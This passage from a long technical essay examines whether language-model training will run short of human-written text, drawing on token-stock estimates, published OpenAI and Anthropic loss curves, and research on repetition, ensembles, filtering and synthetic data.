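Developers can overtrain sparse models too. Microsoft used about 860 tokens per active parameter in a run of only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same ratio, a run the size of Astra's would need 380 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock. OpenAI presumably chose a lower ratio, but the example shows how much the date when text runs out depends on choices developers can change. A company short of text can train a denser or larger model on fewer tokens and accept higher running costs.

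Nesov estimates when language models will run short of text from the training systems that companies are building. At the sparser setting, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the scale of OpenAI's Abilene site, would need 400 trillion tokens, but even the unfiltered Common Crawl has only about 240 trillion. At the less sparse setting, the run would need 280 trillion, which a developer could supply with six passes over 46 trillion good tokens, not many more than Meta reported using for Llama 4 Scout. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, possible in 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion. That would take 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov doubts would work well. He expects companies to use the compute for other things, such as training on video.

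The data limit he describes is therefore soft at the first of these sizes and hard at the second. Both calculations extrapolate from experiments that were thousands of times smaller, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters may change with scale.

A reader of the essay raised another concern, which also applies to the 300 trillion figure. The experiments behind the repetition allowance used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. The reader argued that in a collection of tens of trillions, thousands of pages already explain the same things, so a single pass involves a good deal of repetition and further passes may add less than they did in the experiments. Another reader, replying to a related question, said that even unoriginal text keeps helping, because the rarest facts appear only once in many billions of tokens and a model needs to see them several times. Nobody in the discussion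 had data at the relevant scale. If the first reader is right, the effective stock is smaller than 300 trillion tokens and language models would run out of text sooner.

### Blocked sites, licences and lawsuits

Public text isn't always available for training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Crawlers can ignore the request, but Microsoft's obeys it, and the company also leaves out sites that the US government lists for piracy. Microsoft still collected 1.2 trillion pages, which suggests that most of the web remains open to developers who follow the rules. But the number of pages is a poor measure of their quality, and publishers with valuable archives have the most reason to block crawlers and charge for access.

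Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the supply of free, lawful and high-quality public text is shrinking quickly after years of scraping, but doesn't measure the decline. The article also reports that Snorkel AI, a company that sells ready-made training data, tripled its valuation to more than $3.5 billion in a year. Snorkel has experts set the standards for its specialised datasets, so its growth is better evidence of a shortage of high-quality data than of a shortage of data overall.

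Developers also buy text. Microsoft acquires books and journals from several providers, including publishers, and DeepSeek lists licensed third-party data alongside public data. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's technical report on V4 names neither its datasets nor its licensors, which is common and makes it hard to tell how much of a training set depends on such deals.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement so far, over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Books in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged about 140,000 tokens, so the settlement covers something like 70 billion tokens, at about two cents each. A trillion tokens would cost about $20 billion at that rate, and nobody could afford to assemble a general training set that way. However, the payment was compensation for piracy and not a licence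 fee, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Legal limits therefore threaten the best text more than the total supply. Books and journals make up only 2 per cent of Microsoft's distinct tokens. Under the doubling rule, losing all of them would bring forward the date when models would have used all the text by about a week or two, but it might seriously harm what the model learns.

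### Private text

Search engines index only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and other closed platforms hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020. At four or five tokens each, that comes to about 165 trillion tokens a year.

Training on all private messages would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, and the researchers doubt that anyone will do it. People wrote these messages without expecting a company to train AI on them, so using them would seriously violate their privacy and risk lawsuits. Rival companies also hold different parts of the text, and much of it is small talk. Microsoft used no private customer data for pretraining unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it.

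OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites private data to rebut Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and Sutskever's remark that the world had reached "peak data". Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's trillions of unused tokens. Private data helps more with gaps in coverage than with a shortage of text, since company records and correspondence document kinds of work that people seldom describe in public.

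### Speech, images and video

Speech is the closest substitute for text, because software can transcribe it. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that speech contains at most four or five tokens a second. Even if someone spoke throughout every video, a year of uploads would yield at most 5 trillion tokens. That would usefully add to a collection like Microsoft's, but demand for data doubles each year.

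Images and video could add to the supply of training data, by an amount that depends on how many tokens each is counted as. A study that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image-processing models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 tokens for each image or second of video. At that rate, the world's images equal about 300 trillion tokens and its videos about 1,350 trillion. Adding them would roughly quadruple the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by about two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range for video that extends higher, from 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion tokens.

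These conversions measure the amount of data, which may be a poor guide to how much a language model can learn from it. The problem is worse for other kinds of data. According to the same report, sensors in connected devices could supply 100 quadrillion tokens a year, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate an even larger stock for astronomy and genomics. They set this scientific data aside because it is noisy and repetitive and because nobody knows whether it would improve a model's command of language. Video may be more useful for training systems that learn from it directly than for supplementing text.

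### Web pages written by AI

People could in principle write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. AI systems generate text far more cheaply. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, and AI systems now generate a growing share of new web pages.

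AI-written text makes human text harder to find. Microsoft scores pages with a detector for AI-written content and removes whole sites that contain a lot of it. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages, according to The Decoder. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human writing. *Future of AI Models* (2025) finds that documents in web training data have become more alike, and takes this as an early sign that AI text is making the web more uniform. The paper describes its projection as preliminary and noisy, and documents could also become more alike for other reasons, such as more pages being built from templates.

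AI-written pages can't spoil the text that developers have already stored, so they mostly slow the growth of the usable stock. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that improves them, and that was true before AI began to fill the web. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. Even 10 per cent growth would delay the date in the first worked example by less than five months. If developers could use nothing written after 2026, the shortage would therefore come only slightly sooner, but their models would know less and less about the present.

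## Is a shortage of data already slowing language models?

If text were already running short, each new base model should improve less on the one before, even as developers use more compute, because a larger model makes up for missing text only up to a point. Outsiders could not check this at the leading companies until OpenAI published several years of loss figures on 22 November 2026. Anthropic did the same on 4 December.

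### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out text (text that the models do not see in training) from its own codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then dropped below 0.8 in 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives more exact values for some later models.

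| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use natural logarithms rather than the base-2 logarithms that give bits. A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

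Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 4 to 10 times depending on the fitting method, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

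A straight line fits the early years rather poorly. Nearly all the progress before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the curve then stayed almost flat for close to three years, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released in February 2026, and notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore took until April 2026 to match a model it had released 14 months earlier. Most of the later fall, from about 0.88 to 0.76, took only seven months.

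### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small sample matters less for comparing models than for judging any one of them, because every model is tested on the same easy and hard passages. But the sample may not represent code in general, let alone prose.

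Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary lets a tokenizer cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If o200k needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the test code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the curve hides. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem, but it isn't clear that OpenAI did this. The switch could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it can't explain a fall that began almost two years later.

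The age of the test code could have the opposite effect. If OpenAI's engineers wrote most of it recently, older models would do badly on it partly because their training text predates the software libraries it uses. Progress from older to newer models would then look faster than it was.

Some ordinary training choices also change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer reduces the size of the adjustments towards the end of training, and whether the model learns a second objective alongside predicting the next token. Kaplan raises them because a developer could use them to get round a limit on loss, but a developer that changed them for other reasons would also bend its loss curve.

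Capability tests are a separate check, and they show no change in the pace of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI reports that the index's highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In its data, the record rose from 136.6 at that time to 155.1 in December 2025 and 162.5 by June 2026. That is about 15 points a year in both periods, although OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the first and had begun to fall quickly in the second. METR's own index shows no change in pace either.

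Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Capability tests let a model write as much as it needs, so its score can rise with hardly any change in loss. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of long outputs, which owes much to RL, could have kept progress going through the flat years, and better prediction could have driven more of it in 2026. If the explanation is right, the bend in the loss curve can be real even though overall progress stayed on trend.

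### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures go back to the first Claude model. 机器之心 lists these values, among others:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
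| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1 and GPT-4, for example, came out in the same month with losses of 0.313 and 0.91, but Claude 1 wasn't necessarily three times better at predicting text. Percentage changes are unreliable too, because part of every loss is the unpredictability of the text itself, the E in the formula, and nobody outside the companies knows how large it is for either test set. A 10 per cent fall is a much bigger achievement if most of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

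The loss curves for OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly before 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. How clear the acceleration looks also depends on which models are counted. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, Anthropic's loss fell no faster than its average over the previous three years, but it fell about twice as fast if the line ends at the unreleased model instead. Developers hold finished models back for testing before release, so mixing released and unreleased models makes recent progress look faster.

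### What caused the flat stretch and the later fall?

OpenAI wasn't raising pretraining compute much during its flat years, so the flat curve doesn't show a data shortage. A shortage should flatten the curve even while compute keeps rising. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that came out in the middle of the flat stretch. Its loss was clearly lower, so at least in early 2025, more pretraining still gave a better base model. OpenAI then went back to smaller models and put its effort into RL.

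Counting the same pretraining more than once may also explain some of the flatness. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has a loss of 0.902, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on much the same base model. Three consecutive Claude Sonnet models likewise have a loss of 0.279. A company that spends a year improving an existing base model with RL will show a flat loss curve regardless of how much unused text remains.

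The contrast with Anthropic is more evidence against a general shortage. Both companies could draw on the same public web, but Anthropic's loss kept falling. OpenAI's loss then fell steeply in 2026, although the web had hardly grown.

A simpler explanation, which LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then caught up. The bend in METR's plot coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had also built up far more compute than its earlier models had used. Spud and GPT-6.2 are perhaps five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI had time for further scale-ups in between. gw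 doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat.

If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall in loss should not last. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's progress might return to roughly that pace once it has used up its stored research and spare compute. The unreleased model's 0.732 shows no such slowdown yet.

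More compute probably explains only a small part of the fall in loss. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 took about fifteen times the compute of GPT-4, but its loss was only about 0.03 lower, even with two years of other improvements. If GPT-6.2 took as much compute as GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken, it used roughly three times as much as GPT-4.5, and its loss was 0.115 lower. The tokenizer change could hide part of the earlier gain, and the compute estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, but neither would explain so large a difference. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models on less than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests that developers have been getting much more from each unit of compute.

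The improvement therefore came mostly from better methods, better data, or both, and the published curves can't separate them. Raschka, who takes the curve as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall the extra computing explains. To separate methods from data, OpenAI would also have to publish how many tokens each model was trained on and what they contained. If GPT-6.2 was trained on several times as much text as GPT-4.5, the data had not run out, but if the amount was about the same, OpenAI found ways to get more from it.

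The choice of test text also limits what we can learn from the curve about a shortage. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include. A developer that doubled the share of code in its training data would do better on a test made of code, even if its models had stopped improving at history or medicine. Developers can also have models write new programs and then run them to check that they work, but most prose can't be checked this way. A shortage in other subjects could easily have begun without showing up in OpenAI's figures.

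### Patel and Han's experiment

Anyone can use open models to test methods and data separately, by combining one year's methods with another year's data. Patel and Han (2026) did this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year, they took a public dataset and an openly published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP.

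The recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. Over that period, researchers improved the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), how models track word order, the choice of starting values, and many other details. The datasets changed at least as much. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers trained a program to predict which text improves a model, then used it to filter the pages.

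Patel and Han compared the models using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been a poor measure because the models were trained on different text, and each would have an advantage on test text that resembled its own training text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated training runs with different random starting points.

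At 10^19 FLOP, better data from 2019 to 2025 improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a better dataset helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

If they multiply, the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes are together equivalent to about 44 times the compute over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Data contributes about 1.5 times a year and recipes about 1.24 times. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the progress.

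These models were too small to run out of text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset has more than that. The twelvefold gain would then come from better text rather than more of it, so the experiment is mainly evidence about quality. It can't show what happens when a developer has already trained on all the available text.

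### Why large models may differ

GPT-6 Astra's training is estimated to be a hundred million times larger than these experiments, and Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio carries over. They think better model designs have been valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, the adjustments can become uncontrollably large or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Sparse models and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing a central transformer calculation, helped push these limits back. Experiments that stay far below the limits understate the value of such inventions.

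Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a related point about methods whose benefit grows with scale. In an example with invented numbers, a sparse design saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but has the same effect as quadrupling the compute at 10^25 FLOP. If many real methods behave this way, 3.7 underestimates what better models have contributed at the leading companies.

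The gains from data selection may also shrink as models grow. A small model can retain only a little of its training text, so it benefits a lot from careful selection. A large model has spare capacity, and Patel and Han suggest that it may do better with nearly all the available text, good and bad, because training will pick out what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer training a large model would need dozens of passes over it, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

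They add that leading models may be trained on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends for their size, which would further increase the downside of filtering. A dense model trained at that ratio with 10^27 FLOP would need about 580 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole usable stock, including repetition. Either the largest models are trained well below that ratio, or their developers already rely heavily on text that people did not write.

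### What a shortage would cost

A shortage of text would slow language models more if more of their progress comes from better data. If the small-scale figures held everywhere, six more years of work would make each unit of compute worth 44 times as much, with better recipes contributing a factor of 3.7 and better data a factor of 12. If data stopped improving completely, only the factor of 3.7 would remain. If recipes contributed the factor of 12 instead, and data the factor of 3.7, compute would still become worth 12 times as much without any improvement in data.

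Developers could go on improving their filters after they had collected the whole web, but a shortage limits how much text they can discard. A strict filter that keeps 10 per cent of the raw web text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated would leave 51 trillion tokens, about enough for one pass in a dense training run of Astra's estimated size. A looser filter that keeps 40 per cent would leave 204 trillion. After two more years of fourfold growth in compute, the run would need 232 trillion tokens, or four to five passes over the strict selection and slightly more than one over the looser one. A year later it would need nine passes over the strict selection. Repetition does little harm only up to about four passes, so developers would have to start accepting worse text well before they had used all the text on the web.

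Large models may tolerate low-quality text better than small ones, if Patel and Han are right about spare capacity. But large models also need the most text, so a shortage could affect them more even if quality matters less.

The best early sign of a shortage would therefore be developers loosening their filters, and the published evidence does not show that yet. Microsoft could still discard most of the pages it had crawled. But its training run was less than a hundredth of the size estimated for Astra, and the companies with the largest runs don't publish their filtering rates.

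Synthetic data could prevent the slowdown by adding to the supply. Patel and Han did not test it, but they say that if its gains turn out to be limited, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because there is only one internet and filtering can improve its data only so much. They have no particular reason to expect this, and the steep fall in OpenAI's loss doesn't provide one either, at least for code.

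## Can more computing replace missing text without a new paradigm?

More computing can replace some of the missing text. Developers can use extra compute to train larger models, make more passes over the same text, train several models and average their predictions, or have models write new text. These methods all still teach a model to predict human text or text derived from it, so none would count as a paradigm shift. Researchers working with small models estimate that such methods cut the text needed to reach a given loss by between a quarter and four-fifths. If they saved as much text for the largest models, a shortage would come a few years later.

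### The limit of larger models

The scaling law gives a more exact limit than the rough factor of ten on how much text a larger model alone can save. The loss is E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the model's size, D is the amount of text, A/N^a is the model-size penalty and B/D^b is the text penalty. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to use about 1 per cent less text. The model-size penalty then falls by about a × 1 per cent, and the text penalty rises by about b × 1 per cent. At the best split these changes cancel out, so a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The model-size penalty is therefore b/a times the text penalty, and their sum is (1 + b/a) times the text penalty.

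If the model becomes infinitely large, the model-size penalty disappears, and the text penalty can grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) without making the loss worse than it was. Since the text penalty is B/D^b, the developer can cut the text by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published Chinchilla constants, 0.3392 for a and 0.2849 for b, the possible saving is about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the original data from the coloured points of a published chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla model itself used 20. The refitted constants, 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b, imply about 20 and lower the possible saving to 7.1.

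Most of that saving requires much more compute. With the refitted constants, a developer can reach the same loss with half the text by making the model 2.5 times larger, which takes only 1.3 times the compute. Using a quarter of the text requires a model 17 times larger and 4.3 times the compute, and using a sixth requires a model about 450 times larger and 75 times the compute.

The limit may also be lower than seven. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its text, because it treats the two penalties as independent. The paper's formula raises the sum of the penalties to a power k, which is fitted to the data. The same derivation still works, and k drops out, but the fitted values of a and b change. On two large sets of training runs, the old formula implies possible savings of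 about 14-fold and 8-fold. The new one predicts held-out runs better and implies savings of 7.7-fold and 2.7-fold.

All these fits come from models trained on their text only once. A very large model with little text has to be trained on it many times, and then tends to overfit, memorising details of that text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

### Reading the same text again

The standard estimate of what repetition is worth comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One of the largest made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text can replace:

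D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. This formula doesn't describe those runs, because it allows extra passes to become useless but not harmful.

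Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many times a model can train on the same text before repetition harms it. They trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. A model with 127 million parameters had its lowest loss after about 15 passes, but one with 2 billion had its lowest after about four. At every size, a second pass was worth nearly as much as new text. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes stayed at about four.

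A developer that has already collected the whole web can't give a larger model more text. Each new generation of models would then overfit after fewer passes over the text than the last, and the fivefold allowance for repetition in the estimate of 300 trillion tokens would become too large. However, Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting, so their models probably overfitted after fewer passes than they would have with it.

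The type of text matters too, but researchers disagree about how. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, heavy repetition did the most harm with code and the least with books, and they conclude that predictable text should be repeated fewer times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of passes is higher for subjects where the model's loss is lower, which seems to suggest the opposite. Developers need to know which is right, since they already repeat code and mathematics more than ordinary web pages.

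Sparse models add to the difficulty because they need more text than dense models and gain less from repeating it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares the two after up to 32 passes over the same text and finds that the sparse models overfit faster on every type of text tested.

### More passes take more time

Developers chose most training settings for models that train on each text once. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, changed those settings to suit repetition. The most important change was to the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Smaller batches make each adjustment noisier, and the noise seems to hinder memorising. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, smaller batches raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass,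 together with two changes to how the model represents tokens, raised it to 32. The loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946.

Smaller batches also mean more adjustments, which have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens would need about 214 passes and 340 million adjustments, which would take 6,144 H100 chips 22.6 years. The projection goes far beyond the experiments, and Min offers it only as an illustration.

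By the 6 × N × D rule, that run would take about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A leading developer could afford the compute, but the run would take too long. In Min's simulation, spreading the model over eight times as many chips makes it 3.75 times faster, and the run would still take six years. To finish sooner, the developer would have to use larger batches and lose some of the benefit. Extra chips are therefore less useful for repetition than their total FLOP suggests.

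### Regularisation and ensembles

Weight decay counters overfitting directly. At each adjustment it pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Methods that discourage memorising like this are called regularisation.

Kim and colleagues tested how much regularisation could improve models trained on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. They tuned the weight decay together with the number of passes over the text and the size of each training update. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With that setting, performance kept improving as models got larger, whereas under the standard recipe it eventually got worse.

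They then trained ensembles, groups of models that start from different random values and have their predictions averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models learn different ones. Ensemble members also work best with more passes and less weight decay than a model used alone. Each then overfits more, but averaging seems to make up for it.

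The table gives the best loss the standard recipe achieved and the researchers' estimates of what the other recipes would reach with unlimited compute.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard, at the best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
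| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure. The best ensemble that the researchers actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes through the text, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a compute-optimal model on one pass through 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, so the ensemble used roughly 11,000 times as much computing.

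An ensemble also takes more computing to use, because every member has to process every request. Distillation removes most of that extra work. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.36 for the distilled model. The distilled model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain, and the developer needs the extra computing only once, during training.

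The paper's largest data saving is in mathematics, where good text seems to be running out first. Kim and colleagues further trained a finished Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving.

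That comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage. With 4 billion training tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, but the model trained on the full collection used its makers' original settings. Some of the 17.5 figure therefore comes from better settings, which might have helped the other model as well. The abstract of Kim and colleagues' 2026 conference version omits the figure.

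### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts text from left to right, so it has the same prediction tasks each time it reads a passage. A diffusion language model instead learns by filling gaps. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from whatever remains on both sides. The next pass hides different tokens, so the model learns to predict the same passage in many orders, which makes the passage harder to memorise.

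*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that this makes diffusion models the better choice when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. It uses the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to compare how much each kind of model gains from repeated text.

The main objection is that the comparison was unfair to autoregressive models, because they had too little protection against overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a test of models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was clearly lower, at 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the autoregressive model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so this doesn't prove that the autoregressive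 model was better. But most of the diffusion model's advantage was gone, and the results were similar for a smaller and a larger model.

Hiding tokens does seem to help a little in its own right. The same researchers trained autoregressive models to predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It takes more compute in training but no extra compute when the model is in use. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of diffusion while still building autoregressive models.

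### Keeping the text that filters discard

A developer short of text can also filter out less of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept about 2 per cent. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

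Large models could learn even from text that was deliberately made bad. Adding web pages with all their words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together.

This is the evidence behind Patel and Han's suggestion that the largest models may do better with nearly all the available text. But the larger the collection, the more training it takes before filtering stops helping. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered version would overtake a filtered one at about 10^30 FLOP. That is a thousand times the estimate for Astra, or five years of growth at fourfold a year. Until then, developers would probably do best to relax their filters gradually. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* likewise concludes that a moderate filter with some repetition probably works better than either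 a strict filter with many passes over the data or no filter.

### Having models write the text

In the simplest kind of synthetic pretraining data, a model rewords existing web pages. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models on a mixture of original and reworded pages. The models became better at predicting ordinary web text, even though the reworded pages read quite differently. The benefit levelled off at about 32 rewrites per page, where it was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text.

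The researchers got more out of the same number of rewrites by making longer documents. They either joined all the versions of a page into one "megadoc" or inserted explanations of the reasoning into the page. This raised the benefit to the equivalent of having 1.80 times as much text.

Rewriting text can add only facts that the rewriting model has already learned. It can also present the same facts in different words and a different order, which makes memorizing exact sentences less useful to the new model. If the rewriting model was trained on far more text than the new model, its rewrites may add some of that extra knowledge. An experiment using such a model would then overstate the benefit for a developer whose best model has already been trained on all the available text.

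A result from Kim and colleagues' earlier paper avoids this problem. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the 200 million tokens, had it write more text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model clearly beat the old one and matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. It had no outside source of knowledge, so the original text must have contained more than the first model learned from it. The researchers suggest that a new model with a different random starting point learns some patterns that the first one missed, much as an extra member of an ensemble does.

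### When does model collapse occur?

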